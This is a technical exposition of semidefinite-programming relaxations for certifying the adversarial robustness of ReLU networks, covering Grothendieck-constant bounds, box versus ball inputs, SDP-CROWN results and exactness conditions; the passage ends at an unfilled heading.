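For networks of this kind, the SDP's bound is never more than 1.78 times the true maximum if the output weights are nonnegative, the neurons have no constant terms and the box is centred at zero. This holds whether or not the weights are random, and it follows from an inequality that Alexander Grothendieck proved in 1956.

Take any matrix A of real numbers and consider two maximisation problems. In the discrete problem, one chooses a sign sⱼ = ±1 for each row and a sign xᵢ = ±1 for each column, to make the sum of all the terms Aⱼᵢsⱼxᵢ as large as possible. Call the maximum OPT(A). In the relaxed problem, one chooses a vector of length 1 for each row and column instead, and inner products sⱼ·xᵢ replace the products of signs. Call this maximum SDP(A). It is at least OPT(A), since signs are vectors of length 1 on a line. Grothendieck's inequality states that

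SDP(A) ≤ K · OPT(A),

with the same constant K for matrices of every size. The smallest K that works is Grothendieck's constant. Nobody knows its exact value, but Heilman, Jones and Malavolta (2026), in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant*, proved that it lies between 1.773 and 1.7799. Peng (2026), in *Certified Fourier rounding for the real Grothendieck inequality*, gives a computer-assisted proof of almost the same upper limit, 1.77987.

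It is not obvious that any constant should work for all sizes, but a version of the argument that Heilman and colleagues use is short. Start from the best unit vectors and cut space in two with a random plane through the origin. Replace each vector by +1 if it falls on one side and −1 if it falls on the other. For two vectors with inner product t, the average product of their signs is

(2/π) arcsin t = 0.637t + 0.106t³ + …

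All the coefficients in this series are positive, and they add up to 1. When we multiply the series by the entries of A and sum over all rows and columns, the term in t contributes 0.637 · SDP(A). Any later power tᵏ is also the inner product of two unit vectors, built from products of the original coordinates, so its sum against A is at least −SDP(A). The later coefficients add up to 0.363, so together the later terms contribute at least −0.363 · SDP(A). The signs therefore give an average value of at least (0.637 − 0.363) · SDP(A), or 0.273 · SDP(A), and some choice of signs does at least as well as the average. This proves the inequality with K = 3.66. More careful ways of turning vectors into signs lower the constant to 1.78.

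### From the inequality to the network

Let the inputs lie in [−1, 1] and the output weights cⱼ be nonnegative. Since max(0, t) = (t + |t|)/2, the true objective is

½ Σ cⱼ(yⱼ + |yⱼ|).

This is a convex function of the input, so its maximum is at a corner of the box, where every xᵢ is ±1. Each |yⱼ| is the larger of yⱼ and −yⱼ, or in other words the maximum of sⱼyⱼ over a sign sⱼ. The true maximum is therefore half the maximum of

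Σ cⱼyⱼ + Σ cⱼsⱼyⱼ

over signs xᵢ and sⱼ. Every pre-activation yⱼ is a weighted sum of the xᵢ, so this is almost the discrete problem above. Only the first sum has no sign of its own. Giving it one, s₀, changes nothing, because if the best choice has s₀ = −1, reversing all the signs gives the same value with s₀ = 1. So the true maximum is ½OPT(A), where A has one row cⱼwⱼ for each neuron and one extra row that is the sum of all the others.

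The SDP goes through the same steps with vectors. Its optimum is the maximum of ½ Σ cⱼ(e·yⱼ + ‖yⱼ‖) over input vectors of length at most 1. The length ‖yⱼ‖ is the maximum of sⱼ·yⱼ over unit vectors sⱼ, and e takes the place of s₀. The optimum is ½SDP(A), with the same matrix A. Grothendieck's inequality then gives

true maximum ≤ SDP bound ≤ 1.78 × true maximum.

For the two-neuron example, the ratio is 1.207. Boxes with a different radius for each input satisfy the same inequality, because we can absorb the radii into the weights. The LP has no such guarantee, because the ratio of its bound to the true maximum grows like √n in the random network.

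A better analysis of the SDP cannot improve the constant. Suppose the neurons come in pairs with opposite input weights, w and −w, and all output weights are 1. The two outputs of a pair add up to |w·x|, the extra row of A is zero, and the network's true maximum is OPT of any matrix we choose. So some networks have a ratio arbitrarily close to Grothendieck's constant. Other efficient methods are also unlikely to do better in the worst case. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, cite an earlier result that approximating OPT(A) within a smaller factor is NP-hard if the unique games conjecture, a widely used assumption in complexity theory, is true.

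Wang and colleagues' paper in effect contains this guarantee, though for a different purpose. They estimate how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, by treating the slope of each ReLU as a free choice between 0 and 1 and maximising the resulting rate of change. For one hidden layer, they relax this problem to an SDP and prove that its optimum is within a factor of Grothendieck's constant of the true maximum rate. They also show that their SDP gives the same values as one that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018). That earlier SDP bounds the network's gradient over all inputs and is not the basic SDP. But when the output weights are nonnegative, there are no constant terms and the box is centred, the maximum rate of change that Wang and colleagues define equals the true maximum of the network, and all three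 SDPs have the same optimum.

The worst case may be rare. On a trained network with 16 hidden neurons, Wang and colleagues could compute the exact value, 175.24, by trying every combination of slopes. Their SDP gave 185.18, about 6% higher.

### Where the guarantee stops

The margin is a difference of two scores, so its output weights almost always have mixed signs. The lemma still applies because it depends only on the length of c. If half of the 1,000 output weights are +1 and half are −1, the LP's bound is at least 250,000, because the LP still allows neurons with positive weights to equal half their maximum when x = 0. The SDP's bound is still at most 63,000. For random weights, the SDP's bound still grows at the same rate as the true maximum. Setting each input to the sign of its total effect on the weighted sum of pre-activations gives a true value of about 12,600.

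The factor of 1.78 does not hold for arbitrary weights. A neuron with a negative output weight contributes −|yⱼ| where the derivation requires +|yⱼ|, and −|yⱼ| can't be written as a maximum over signs. Bollig's network, which has a single negative output weight, slightly exceeds the limit, with a ratio of 1.80. It is easy to build networks with much larger ratios. One example has a single input x in [−1, 1], two identical neurons z₁ = z₂ = ReLU(x), and the objective z₁ − 0.99z₂. The true maximum is 0.01. In the SDP, the vector x can have length 1 and be perpendicular to e, which allows z₁ = ½ while z₂ = 0. The SDP's bound is therefore at least 50 times the true maximum, and replacing 0.99 with 0.999 makes it at least 500 times. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) uses an SDP to search for adversarial inputs to networks with one hidden layer and output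 weights of either sign, but it offers guarantees only under extra regularity conditions on the SDP's solution.

The guarantee also fails when neurons have constant terms. The neuron ReLU(x − 1) is always zero for x in [−1, 1], but the SDP lets it reach ¼ when the vector x has length 1 and makes an angle of 60° with e. Moving the centre of the box away from zero has the same effect, because each neuron's value at the new centre acts as a constant term. The guarantee therefore applies to almost no real images, and it doesn't extend to deeper networks either. A hidden layer's outputs are never negative, so the box that bounds them, which is the next layer's input box, can't be centred at zero unless all the outputs are zero.

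*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest adversarial perturbation of every ReLU network within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons and perturbations are measured by the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs. Under the same assumption and measure, no relaxation solvable in polynomial time can extend a constant-factor guarantee to all ReLU networks.

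## Why the gap is wider when inputs lie in a ball

A box lets every input reach its limit at the same time. In a ball of radius ρ, the squares of the changes must add up to at most ρ², so a large change to one input leaves less room for changes to the others. For an MNIST image, with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 1 is enough to turn one black pixel white or to change every pixel by 1/28. The smallest box around this ball lets every pixel change by 1 at once, and its corners are 28 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface (√n times for n inputs). LP-based verifiers treat each neuron's range separately, much as if the inputs filled this box, whereas the SDP can use the ball itself.

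### The same network on a box and on a ball

When n neurons zᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) each have their own input, maximising the sum of their outputs over the box [−1, 1]ⁿ splits into n separate problems. The true maximum is n, and both relaxations give exactly this value.

On the unit ball, the true maximum is only √n, which the network reaches when every input is 1/√n. Each input taken alone still ranges over [−1, 1], because any one of them can use up the whole budget. The LP's upper lines are therefore the same as on the box, and adding them gives

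Σzᵢ ≤ ½Σxᵢ + n/2.

Adding the ball to the LP as a constraint on the inputs limits Σxᵢ to √n, but the term n/2 remains.

The SDP states the ball as one constraint on the matrix P. If the centre is x̄, the constraint is

Σ(P[xᵢ²] − 2x̄ᵢP[xᵢ] + x̄ᵢ²) ≤ ρ²,

or in terms of the Gram vectors, Σ‖xᵢ − x̄ᵢe‖² ≤ ρ². In the example, the squared lengths ‖xᵢ‖² add up to at most 1. No output can exceed ‖xᵢ‖, and by Cauchy–Schwarz the lengths add up to at most √n, so the SDP is exact. For n = 784, the three values are:

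| Input set | True maximum | SDP | Triangle LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box [−1, 1] | 784 | 784 | 784 |
| Unit ball | 28 | 28 | 406 |

The ball constraint also limits the perpendicular parts of the input vectors, which cause the SDP's errors. At the centre of the enclosing box, their squared lengths can add up to nρ². In the ball, the sum is at most ρ² minus the input's squared distance from the centre. The perpendicular parts must therefore be zero everywhere on the ball's surface, but only at the corners of the box. Where they are zero, every input vector lies along e and the first hidden layer's outputs cannot exceed their true values.

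A ball widens the gap only for some networks. For the random network of the previous section with n inputs and n neurons, the LP's bound on a box was at least √n/4 times the SDP's. For a ball of radius ρ, the same arguments give at least ½ρn√n for the LP and at most about 2ρn for the SDP, so the ratio is again at least about √n/4. Dense random weights already restrict the neurons jointly when the inputs lie in a box, while a ball restricts them jointly even when they share no inputs.

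### Putting the ball into bound propagation

The full SDP is too slow for large networks, so *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu et al.) uses a small SDP to improve the linear bounds of a fast verifier. It minimises the correct class's lead over a wrong one, so the bounds here are lower bounds, and larger values are tighter.

Consider one layer in which ReLU acts directly on the inputs, with output weights c. Bound propagation looks for slopes g and an offset h such that

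c·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x + h

for every x in the enclosing box. It then minimises the right-hand side over the ball, which gives g·x̄ − ρ‖g‖ + h. This last step uses the true input set, but the offset h is lower than necessary because the inequality must also hold at the corners of the box. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes and recomputes the offset so that the inequality holds on the ball.

To do this, it splits each input into a positive and a negative part, x = u − v, where u = max(0, x) and v = max(0, −x). One of them is always zero, so x² = u² + v². The best offset is the smallest value on the ball of

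c·ReLU(x) − g·x = Σ[(cᵢ − gᵢ)uᵢ + gᵢvᵢ].

Chiu and colleagues relax this problem to an SDP with a separate 3×3 matrix for each coordinate, covering 1, uᵢ and vᵢ. Only the ball constraint connects the coordinates, so after they solve the rest of the dual problem by hand, a single multiplier λ remains. Their Theorem 4.1 states that for any slopes g and any λ > 0, a valid offset is

h = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖x̄‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ], where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̄ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̄ᵢ, 0).

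We can check this formula without any SDP theory. Inside the ball, the quantity ½λ(‖x − x̄‖² − ρ²) is never positive, so adding it to the objective can only lower the minimum. The new objective is a constant, ½λ(‖x̄‖² − ρ²), plus a separate term for each coordinate. Since either uᵢ or vᵢ is zero, this term is either

(cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̄ᵢ)uᵢ + ½λuᵢ² or (gᵢ + λx̄ᵢ)vᵢ + ½λvᵢ².

The smallest value that either can take is −φᵢ²/(2λ), and adding these to the constant gives h.

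The multiplier λ penalizes squared distance from the centre equally in every coordinate. SDP-CROWN needs one multiplier per layer, whereas a full SDP needs about n² matrix entries for a layer of n neurons. The verifier tunes λ and the slopes by gradient ascent.

### A ball centred at zero

When x̄ = 0, φ no longer depends on λ, and the best choice is λ = ‖φ‖/ρ. This gives Theorem 5.2, in which the offset is

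h = −ρ‖min(c − g, g, 0)‖₂,

with the minimum taken coordinate by coordinate. For the slopes that bound propagation uses, the vector inside the norm is simply min(g, 0). Bound propagation's own offset is −ρ‖min(g, 0)‖₁. The two formulas differ only in the norm. The 1-norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, as if every input could change by ρ at once, while the 2-norm is the Euclidean length. Their ratio is √n when all n entries are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero, so the improvement in the offset is at most a factor of √n.

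Theorem 5.3 shows that no better offset exists for the same slopes. For each coordinate, the worst input uses either the positive or the negative part, whichever lowers the objective more. The objective is then a linear function of the sizes of the changes, and some input in the ball attains its minimum.

Chiu and colleagues illustrate the theorems with f(x) = −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the unit disc. Both slopes are −½, and subtracting the linear part leaves

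f(x) + ½x₁ + ½x₂ = −½(|x₁| + |x₂|).

The offset must be at most the minimum of this expression. The expression equals −1 at the corners of the square around the disc, and this is the offset from bound propagation. On the disc, |x₁| + |x₂| never exceeds √2, so SDP-CROWN can use −0.707. Adding the linear part's minimum of −0.707 gives lower bounds on f of −1.707 for bound propagation and −1.414 for SDP-CROWN. The true minimum is −√2 ≈ −1.414, at x₁ = x₂ = 0.707, so SDP-CROWN's bound is exact.

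These theorems cover one layer with a ball centred at zero, and no similar formula is known for the improvement in general. Chiu and colleagues also work through a network with two hidden layers that computes −|x₁ − x₂| on a disc of radius 1 around (1, 1). SDP-CROWN gives a lower bound of −√2, which is the true minimum, and bound propagation gives −2. The −2 comes from using interval arithmetic for the intermediate bounds, which lets x₁ − x₂ range over [−2, 2]. If bound propagation computes that range over the disc, as CROWN normally would, it gets [−√2, √2] and also reaches −√2. The example therefore doesn't show that SDP-CROWN improves on CROWN when CROWN computes its intermediate bounds over the disc.

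In a deep network, SDP-CROWN needs a ball around the pre-activations of every layer. A layer with weight matrix W multiplies distances by at most its operator norm ‖W‖, and a ReLU never increases them. The simplest valid radius is therefore ρ multiplied by the norms of all the weight matrices up to that layer. If these norms are large, the balls quickly become too big to be useful.

### The full SDP against the LP

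Before SDP-CROWN, *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2023) measured how much the full SDP gains over the LP when inputs lie in a ball. It used three of the MNIST networks on which Salman and colleagues had demonstrated the convex relaxation barrier, each with two hidden layers. The LP included the ball as a constraint. Both methods used the tightest pre-activation bounds that LPs can provide, so the difference between their results comes from the relaxation alone.

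Writing P as UUᵀ, where U has at most ten columns, makes the SDP faster to solve but nonconvex. The solver also returns dual multipliers that give a valid bound even if it has not found the optimum. The table shows how many of 1,000 test images each method verified. Branch and bound here means α,β-CROWN, which splits unstable neurons into on and off cases, run with a limit of 300 seconds. The ceiling is the number of images on which an attack failed to find a mistake.

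| Training | ρ | LP | Branch and bound | Full SDP | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.3 | 728 | 797 | 911 | 916 |
| Normal | 0.7 | 37 | 124 | 381 | 485 |
| Against attacks | 1.0 | 209 | 672 | 762 | 774 |
| Against attacks | 1.5 | 11 | 248 | 411 | 471 |
| Against the LP bound | 1.0 | 411 | 641 | 730 | 755 |
| Against the LP bound | 1.5 | 23 | 316 | 391 | 505 |

At the smaller radii, the SDP verified nearly every image that the attack could not break. For the network trained against the LP bound, the LP was almost exact on the box used in training, but on a ball of radius 1 it failed to verify almost half of the images that the SDP verified. The SDP took 38 to 218 seconds per image, and the LP took 8 to 20.

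Chiu and Zhang also tested deeper networks. With nine hidden layers, the SDP was looser than the LP when they left out the pre-activation bounds, but it remained much tighter when they included them.

### SDP-CROWN on larger networks

Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN on nine networks, using the first 200 test images for each. The largest had 65,546 neurons. They also included a plain Lipschitz bound, which multiplies the norms of the weight matrices to limit how fast the margin can change with distance from x̄. For three of the networks, the table gives the verified accuracy, which is the percentage of images that the network classifies correctly and the method proves robust. A dash means the method was too slow to run.

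| | Small MNIST network, ρ = 1 | Medium MNIST network, ρ = 0.3 | Large CIFAR-10 network, ρ = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest LP | 9% | 10% | – |
| Bound propagation (α-CROWN) | 1.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Bound propagation with case splits | 36–41% | 16–19.5% | 5–6% |
| Plain Lipschitz bound | 29% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% | 81.5% | 63.5% |
| Full SDP | 53% | – | – |
| Ceiling from attacks | 54% | 84.5% | 72.5% |

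On the small network, the full SDP came within a point of the ceiling but took about 18 minutes per image. SDP-CROWN took 2.5 seconds per image, though it verified fewer images than the methods with case splits. On the large network, SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds and verified at least ten times as many images as any bound propagation method.

The figure of 53% may be slightly too high. When the group repeated the experiment on the small network in 2026, attacks lowered the ceiling to 50.5%. A correct verifier can't exceed a valid ceiling for the same images and allowed inputs, so either the two experiments used different images or allowed inputs, or one of the figures is wrong.

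How Chiu and colleagues trained the networks matters more. They retrained all nine with a penalty on the norms of the weight matrices to bring the product of these norms close to 1. They did this so that the networks would be robust enough for a meaningful comparison, but it also suits any method that tracks distances. The plain Lipschitz bound takes about a second and ignores which neurons are on or off, yet it beat every bound propagation method on the medium and large networks. Part of SDP-CROWN's lead over bound propagation therefore comes from the training. The retraining also made the networks less accurate. The small MNIST network classifies only 79% of unperturbed images correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 98% on the same task.

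### Networks without the retraining

Chiu and colleagues' 2026 follow-up, *Affine-Image Propagation*, adds five networks from earlier work that had no such penalty. Each shares an architecture with one of the retrained networks, so comparing the two shows what the penalty does. The table compares four of the five with their retrained counterparts. The norm product is the product of the norms of all the weight matrices, and the other columns give verified accuracy or an upper bound on it.

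| Architecture and training | ρ | Norm product | Lipschitz bound | SDP-CROWN | New method | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, retrained | 0.3 | 1.14 | 77.5% | 81.5% | 84% | 84.5% |
| MNIST, normal | 0.15 | 1,132 | 0% | 42% | 69% | 98% |
| MNIST, against attacks | 0.25 | 514 | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, retrained | 24/255 | 0.99 | 39% | 49% | 51.5% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 8/255 | 325 | 0% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 75.5% |
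| CIFAR-10, against attacks | 32/255 | 632 | 0% | 9% | 39.5% | 63.5% |

Without the penalty, the Lipschitz bound verified nothing and SDP-CROWN fell far below the ceiling. SDP-CROWN still did better than α-CROWN, which verified at most 5% on these networks. On the CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks, however, SDP-CROWN verified only 9%, while bound propagation with case splits verified 12.5% to 13.5%.

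The weakness comes from the balls around the intermediate layers. A weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which may be long in some directions and narrow in others. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5) turns the unit disc into an ellipse with half-axes of about 1.62 and 0.62. The smallest disc containing this ellipse has a radius of about 1.62, so it is 2.6 times too wide in the narrow direction. SDP-CROWN can also use ellipsoids, but only ones whose axes line up with the coordinates, and these fit a tilted ellipsoid poorly. Retraining reduces the weakness by keeping the norms small.

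Reusing the slopes from bound propagation causes a second loss of tightness. These slopes suit the enclosing box, but when the ball is not centred at zero, they may not be the best slopes for the ball, even with the best choice of λ.

The new method chooses the slopes freely and keeps the ellipsoid tilted by requiring the pre-activations to equal Wx + b for some x in the previous layer's ellipsoid. Enforcing this exactly would bring back a large semidefinite constraint, which requires σI − M to be positive semidefinite, where M depends on W and on one multiplier per neuron. SDP-CROWN in effect replaces M with an upper bound on its norm. The new method instead rescales the rows and columns of M and requires σ to be at least the sum of the absolute values in each row. This condition is stricter than necessary, but it is quick to check and loses little tightness when the large entries of M lie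 near the diagonal, as they often do in convolutional networks.

On the networks without the penalty, the new method took between 4 and 25 seconds per image. With case splits added, it verified 96.5% of images at a radius of 0.25 on the MNIST network trained against attacks. The retrained network with the same architecture classifies only 87.5% of unperturbed images correctly, so it could not reach 96.5% at any radius. On the three CIFAR-10 networks without the penalty, the best result is still 11 to 14.5 percentage points below the ceiling. Some of this gap may come from images that a stronger attack would break, and some comes from looseness, because the errors in each layer's ellipsoid carry over into later layers.

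## When the bound is exact for one hidden layer

In the examples so far, the SDP bound was exact when each neuron took one coordinate of an input in a ball, but about 21% too high for the two neurons ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on a box. Several researchers have looked for conditions that guarantee an exact bound. With one hidden layer, any error starts with an input vector that points away from e, so every such condition must rule out these vectors at the optimum.

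### Recovering a real input

Every true worst input corresponds to a matrix P of rank one. The SDP's bound is therefore exact if and only if it has an optimal matrix of rank one, meaning that all the Gram vectors lie along e. Checking the input vectors is enough, because if they lie along e, each neuron's spherical cap shrinks to the true output.

Zhang also requires the rank-one solution to be unique, because an interior-point solver returns a solution of the highest available rank. Two rank-one solutions always produce a third of higher rank. Suppose that two different inputs are both optimal, and that they give some coordinate the values a and b. The average of their two matrices is also optimal, because the SDP's allowed set is convex and its objective is linear. The average assigns this coordinate the vector

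½(a + b)e + ½(a − b)f,

where f is a unit vector perpendicular to e. This vector lies along e only if a = b.

For example, let x range over [−1, 1] and maximise ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. The true maximum is 1, at both ends of the interval. In the SDP, the two ceilings add up to ‖x‖, which is at most 1, so the bound is exact. But every vector x of length 1 is optimal. An interior-point solver treats the two ends alike and returns a solution whose recovered input, e·x, is 0, where the true output is 0 rather than 1. The bound is still correct, so it can be used to prove robustness, but uniqueness matters if the user also wants the worst input.

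### Zhang's target problem

The margin problem fixes a set of inputs and looks for the worst output. Zhang studies a problem that goes the other way. It fixes a target ẑ for the hidden layer's outputs and looks for the smallest change to an input x̂ that brings the outputs within a distance ρ of the target:

minimise ‖x − x̂‖ subject to ‖ReLU(Wx) − ẑ‖ ≤ ρ.

The SDP minimises the sum of the squared distances ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢe‖². This sum includes the perpendicular parts of the input vectors xᵢ, so minimising it keeps the vectors short without a box or ball around x̂. The SDP's value is a lower bound on the true distance.

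Solving the target problem exactly doesn't prove that a network is robust. The outputs for which a wrong class scores higher than the right one form a half-space. If the ball of radius ρ around ẑ lies inside that half-space, any solution of the target problem is a successful attack, so its distance from x̂ is an upper bound on the size of the smallest attack. The target problem matches the problem of finding the smallest attack only in the limit where ρ grows to infinity and ẑ moves away with it, because the ball then becomes a half-space.

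Zhang tested this limit on a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. The SDP was exact for ρ between 0.07 and 0.4 and for ρ above 60. Between 0.4 and 60 it was loose, although the network still misclassified the input in the top row of P. Below 0.07 the SDP had no solution, which proves that no input gives outputs that close to the target.

### One neuron

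For a single neuron z = ReLU(x), the problem is to minimise |x − x̂| subject to |ReLU(x) − ẑ| ≤ ρ. Anyone can solve this by hand, which makes it a good test of the SDP. Zhang's Theorem 2.1 states that the SDP is exact, with a unique solution, if and only if

ρ ≥ |ẑ| or ρ < ẑ/(1 − min(0, x̂/ẑ)).

For a positive target ẑ, an output of 0 is close enough if ρ ≥ ẑ, and the solution is then x̂ unless x̂ is too large. If x̂ is also positive, the right-hand condition becomes ρ < ẑ, so the two conditions cover every ρ. The SDP can therefore be loose only if the neuron is off at x̂ and must be on to come within ρ of the target, and even then only for ρ between ẑ²/(ẑ + |x̂|) and ẑ.

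This band comes from the geometry of the cap. For a given vector x, the output vector z lies on or inside a sphere with centre x/2 that passes through the origin. The SDP needs some such z within ρ of the point ẑe. If ẑe is above the cap, its distance from the sphere is ‖ẑe − x/2‖ − ‖x‖/2. Requiring this to be at most ρ, and doubling both sides, gives

‖x − 2ẑe‖ − ‖x‖ ≤ 2ρ.

The points whose distances from the origin and 2ẑe differ by a constant form one branch of a hyperbola, here with its tip at (ẑ − ρ)e. The tip is the true solution, because ẑ − ρ is the smallest input whose output is close enough to the target. The SDP finds the point on or beyond this curve that is nearest to x̂e, and it is exact if that point is the tip.

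From the tip, the curve bends back on both sides towards x̂e. How sharply it bends depends on its radius of curvature there, which is (ẑ² − ρ²)/ρ. If x̂e is closer to the tip than this radius, the tip is the nearest point. If x̂e is farther away, the curve bends sharply enough to bring points on its sides closer than the tip. The distance from x̂e to the tip is ẑ − ρ − x̂, so the tip wins when

ẑ − ρ − x̂ < (ẑ² − ρ²)/ρ, or more simply ẑ − x̂ < ẑ²/ρ.

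This is the right-hand condition in the theorem, for a neuron that is off at x̂.

Now let x̂ = −1 and ẑ = 1. For any ρ below 1, the true solution is x = 1 − ρ, at a distance of 2 − ρ. For the SDP, write a point on the curve as (u, v), where u is its position along e and v is the length of its perpendicular part. The curve satisfies u = 1 − ρs, where s = √(1 + v²/(1 − ρ²)) is at least 1. The squared distance from x̂e is then

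(u + 1)² + v² = s² − 4ρs + 3 + ρ².

This is smallest at s = 2ρ if ρ is at least 0.5, and at s = 1, the tip, if ρ is below 0.5. For ρ between 0.5 and 1, the SDP's value is √(3(1 − ρ²)).

| ρ | True distance | SDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.386 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.039 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.755 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.244 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Theorem 2.1 classifies ρ = 0.5 as loose, but the SDP's value there is still correct. At ρ = 0.8, the SDP gives √1.08, or about 1.04. Its vector x has position −0.28 and length 0.8, so the true neuron would output 0. The SDP's output vector has position 0.24 and lies exactly 0.8 from e, the maximum allowed. Turning x away from e allows this positive output and gives a smaller objective value than moving x to the positive value that the real neuron needs.

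As the last rows illustrate, the SDP's lower bound can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the true distance, even for one neuron. Just below ρ = 1, the true neuron must be on, so the input has to move by at least 1. At ρ = 1, the input need not move. The true distance therefore jumps from 1 to 0, while the SDP's value falls smoothly to 0.

### A whole layer

With several neurons, the input vectors must satisfy one hyperbola condition per neuron at the same time, and no simple formula gives the nearest point. Zhang's Theorem 2.2 gives sufficient conditions instead. Let ẑmin be the smallest target and let κ = ‖W‖² · ‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞, where the last factor is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the inverse matrix. The SDP is exact if x̂ already satisfies the constraint, so that no change is needed, or if

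ρ < ẑmin/(2(1 + κ)) and every entry of Wx̂ − ẑ is smaller in size than ẑmin²/(2ρκ).

Every target must be positive, ρ must be small compared with the smallest target, and the pre-activations at x̂ must not be too far from the targets. κ measures how close the neurons' weight vectors are to being redundant. It is 1 when they are perpendicular and have equal length, as for ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂), κ is about 41, and ρ must be less than about 1/84 of the smallest target. If the layer has more neurons than inputs, WWᵀ has no inverse and only the trivial case remains.

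These conditions are stricter than necessary. In the example with x̂ = −1 and ẑ = 1, they guarantee exactness for ρ below 0.25, but the SDP is exact up to 0.5. Zhang also found rank-one solutions in tests on wide layers that the theorem doesn't cover.

More seriously, the theorem applies only to problems that are easy without it. If ρ is less than every target, each neuron's output must be positive, so every neuron must be on. The layer is then linear over all feasible inputs, and the target problem reduces to minimising ‖x − x̂‖ subject to ‖Wx − ẑ‖ ≤ ρ, which is convex. A standard solver can solve this exactly with far less computation than the SDP. The theorem shows that the SDP is exact in these cases, but it doesn't cover layers where the hard part is deciding which neurons are on.

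### A test for the margin problem

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization*, give a condition for the margin problem itself, with inputs in a box. It can hold even when some neurons are unstable. Suppose that an attack has found a local maximum x* of the objective Σcⱼzⱼ, at which no pre-activation is zero. The condition uses three sets of numbers:

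- εᵢ, half the width of the box in input i,
- gᵢ, the slope of the objective with respect to input i at x*,
- sⱼ = |yⱼ|, the distance of neuron j's pre-activation from zero at x*.

Their Theorem 1 states that x* is the true worst input, and that the relaxation is exact, if the matrix

D − Σⱼ (max(cⱼ, 0)/(2sⱼ)) wⱼwⱼᵀ

is positive semidefinite. Here D is the diagonal matrix with entries |gᵢ|/εᵢ, and wⱼ is the column of input weights of neuron j. The condition therefore asks for steep slopes and for pre-activations far from zero, relative to the size of the box. Only neurons with positive output weights count against it. If every output weight is negative, the condition holds automatically, and in that case the objective is concave and any local maximum is the true one.

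One can prove the theorem by writing down an upper bound that equals the objective at x*. Start with the objective and add a multiple of each constraint of the basic SDP:

- λⱼ = max(cⱼ, 0)/sⱼ times the ReLU equation's term zⱼ(yⱼ − zⱼ),
- |gᵢ|/(2εᵢ) times the input bound's term εᵢ² − (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)², where x̄ is the centre of the box,
- for each neuron with a negative output weight, |cⱼ| times zⱼ − yⱼ if the neuron is on at x*, or times zⱼ if it is off.

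For values of x and z that the network can produce, these added terms are never negative, so the sum is an upper bound on the objective. At x* they are all zero, because x* lies on the boundary of the box in every coordinate with a nonzero slope. With x and z treated as free variables, the sum is a quadratic function whose slope at x* is zero in every direction. It is concave exactly when the matrix condition holds, and its maximum is then at x*, where the upper bound equals the true objective. The SDP imposes the same constraints on the entries of P, so its bound is at most this maximum, and the SDP is therefore exact.

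This argument doesn't use the bounds on hidden activations in Dvijotham and colleagues' relaxation, so the theorem holds for the basic SDP with one hidden layer. Checking the theorem's condition requires only an attack to find x* and a single eigenvalue calculation, without solving an SDP.

For one neuron z = ReLU(x) with x in [l, u] and l < 0 < u, the maximum is at x = u. The slope is 1, the pre-activation is u, and half the width is (u − l)/2. The condition becomes

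2/(u − l) ≥ 1/(2u), or |l| ≤ 3u.

This threshold is sharp for the basic SDP. On [−3, 1], the SDP's bound is 1, which is correct. On [−5, 1], the SDP can reach a larger value when the vector x is not aligned with e. The maximum occurs when x has position 0.25 and length 2, which gives a bound of (0.25 + 2)/2 = 1.125. The neuron is unstable in both cases, so the theorem covers at least some problems in which a neuron's state is not known in advance.

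The condition fails for the two neurons ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Along the edge of the box where both neurons are on, their outputs sum to 2x₁, which has slope zero in x₂. The entry of D for x₂ is therefore zero, but x₂ has nonzero weights in both neurons, so the matrix cannot be positive semidefinite. In the SDP's false solution, x₂ turns away from e, which increases the output without any offsetting loss because the objective doesn't depend on x₂ on that edge.

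The same problem is likely to arise in image classifiers. The condition implies an inequality for each input i,

|gᵢ|/εᵢ ≥ Σⱼ max(cⱼ, 0)wⱼᵢ²/(2sⱼ).

The slope gᵢ on the left-hand side is a sum of positive and negative contributions that may largely cancel, while the terms on the right are squares, so they cannot cancel. A single pixel with a small slope and ordinary weights is enough to violate the condition. Dvijotham and colleagues argue that networks trained against attacks are likely to satisfy it, citing evidence that such training makes a network nearly linear around its worst-case inputs. Near-linearity would shrink the right-hand side by keeping the pre-activations away from zero, but it would not by itself prevent small slopes.

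Theorem 2 extends the result to deeper networks. It requires a similar inequality at every layer, and loosening the requirement at one layer tightens it at the next. Satisfying all of them together is therefore harder than satisfying the condition in Theorem 1.

### DeepSDP, and a claim about balls

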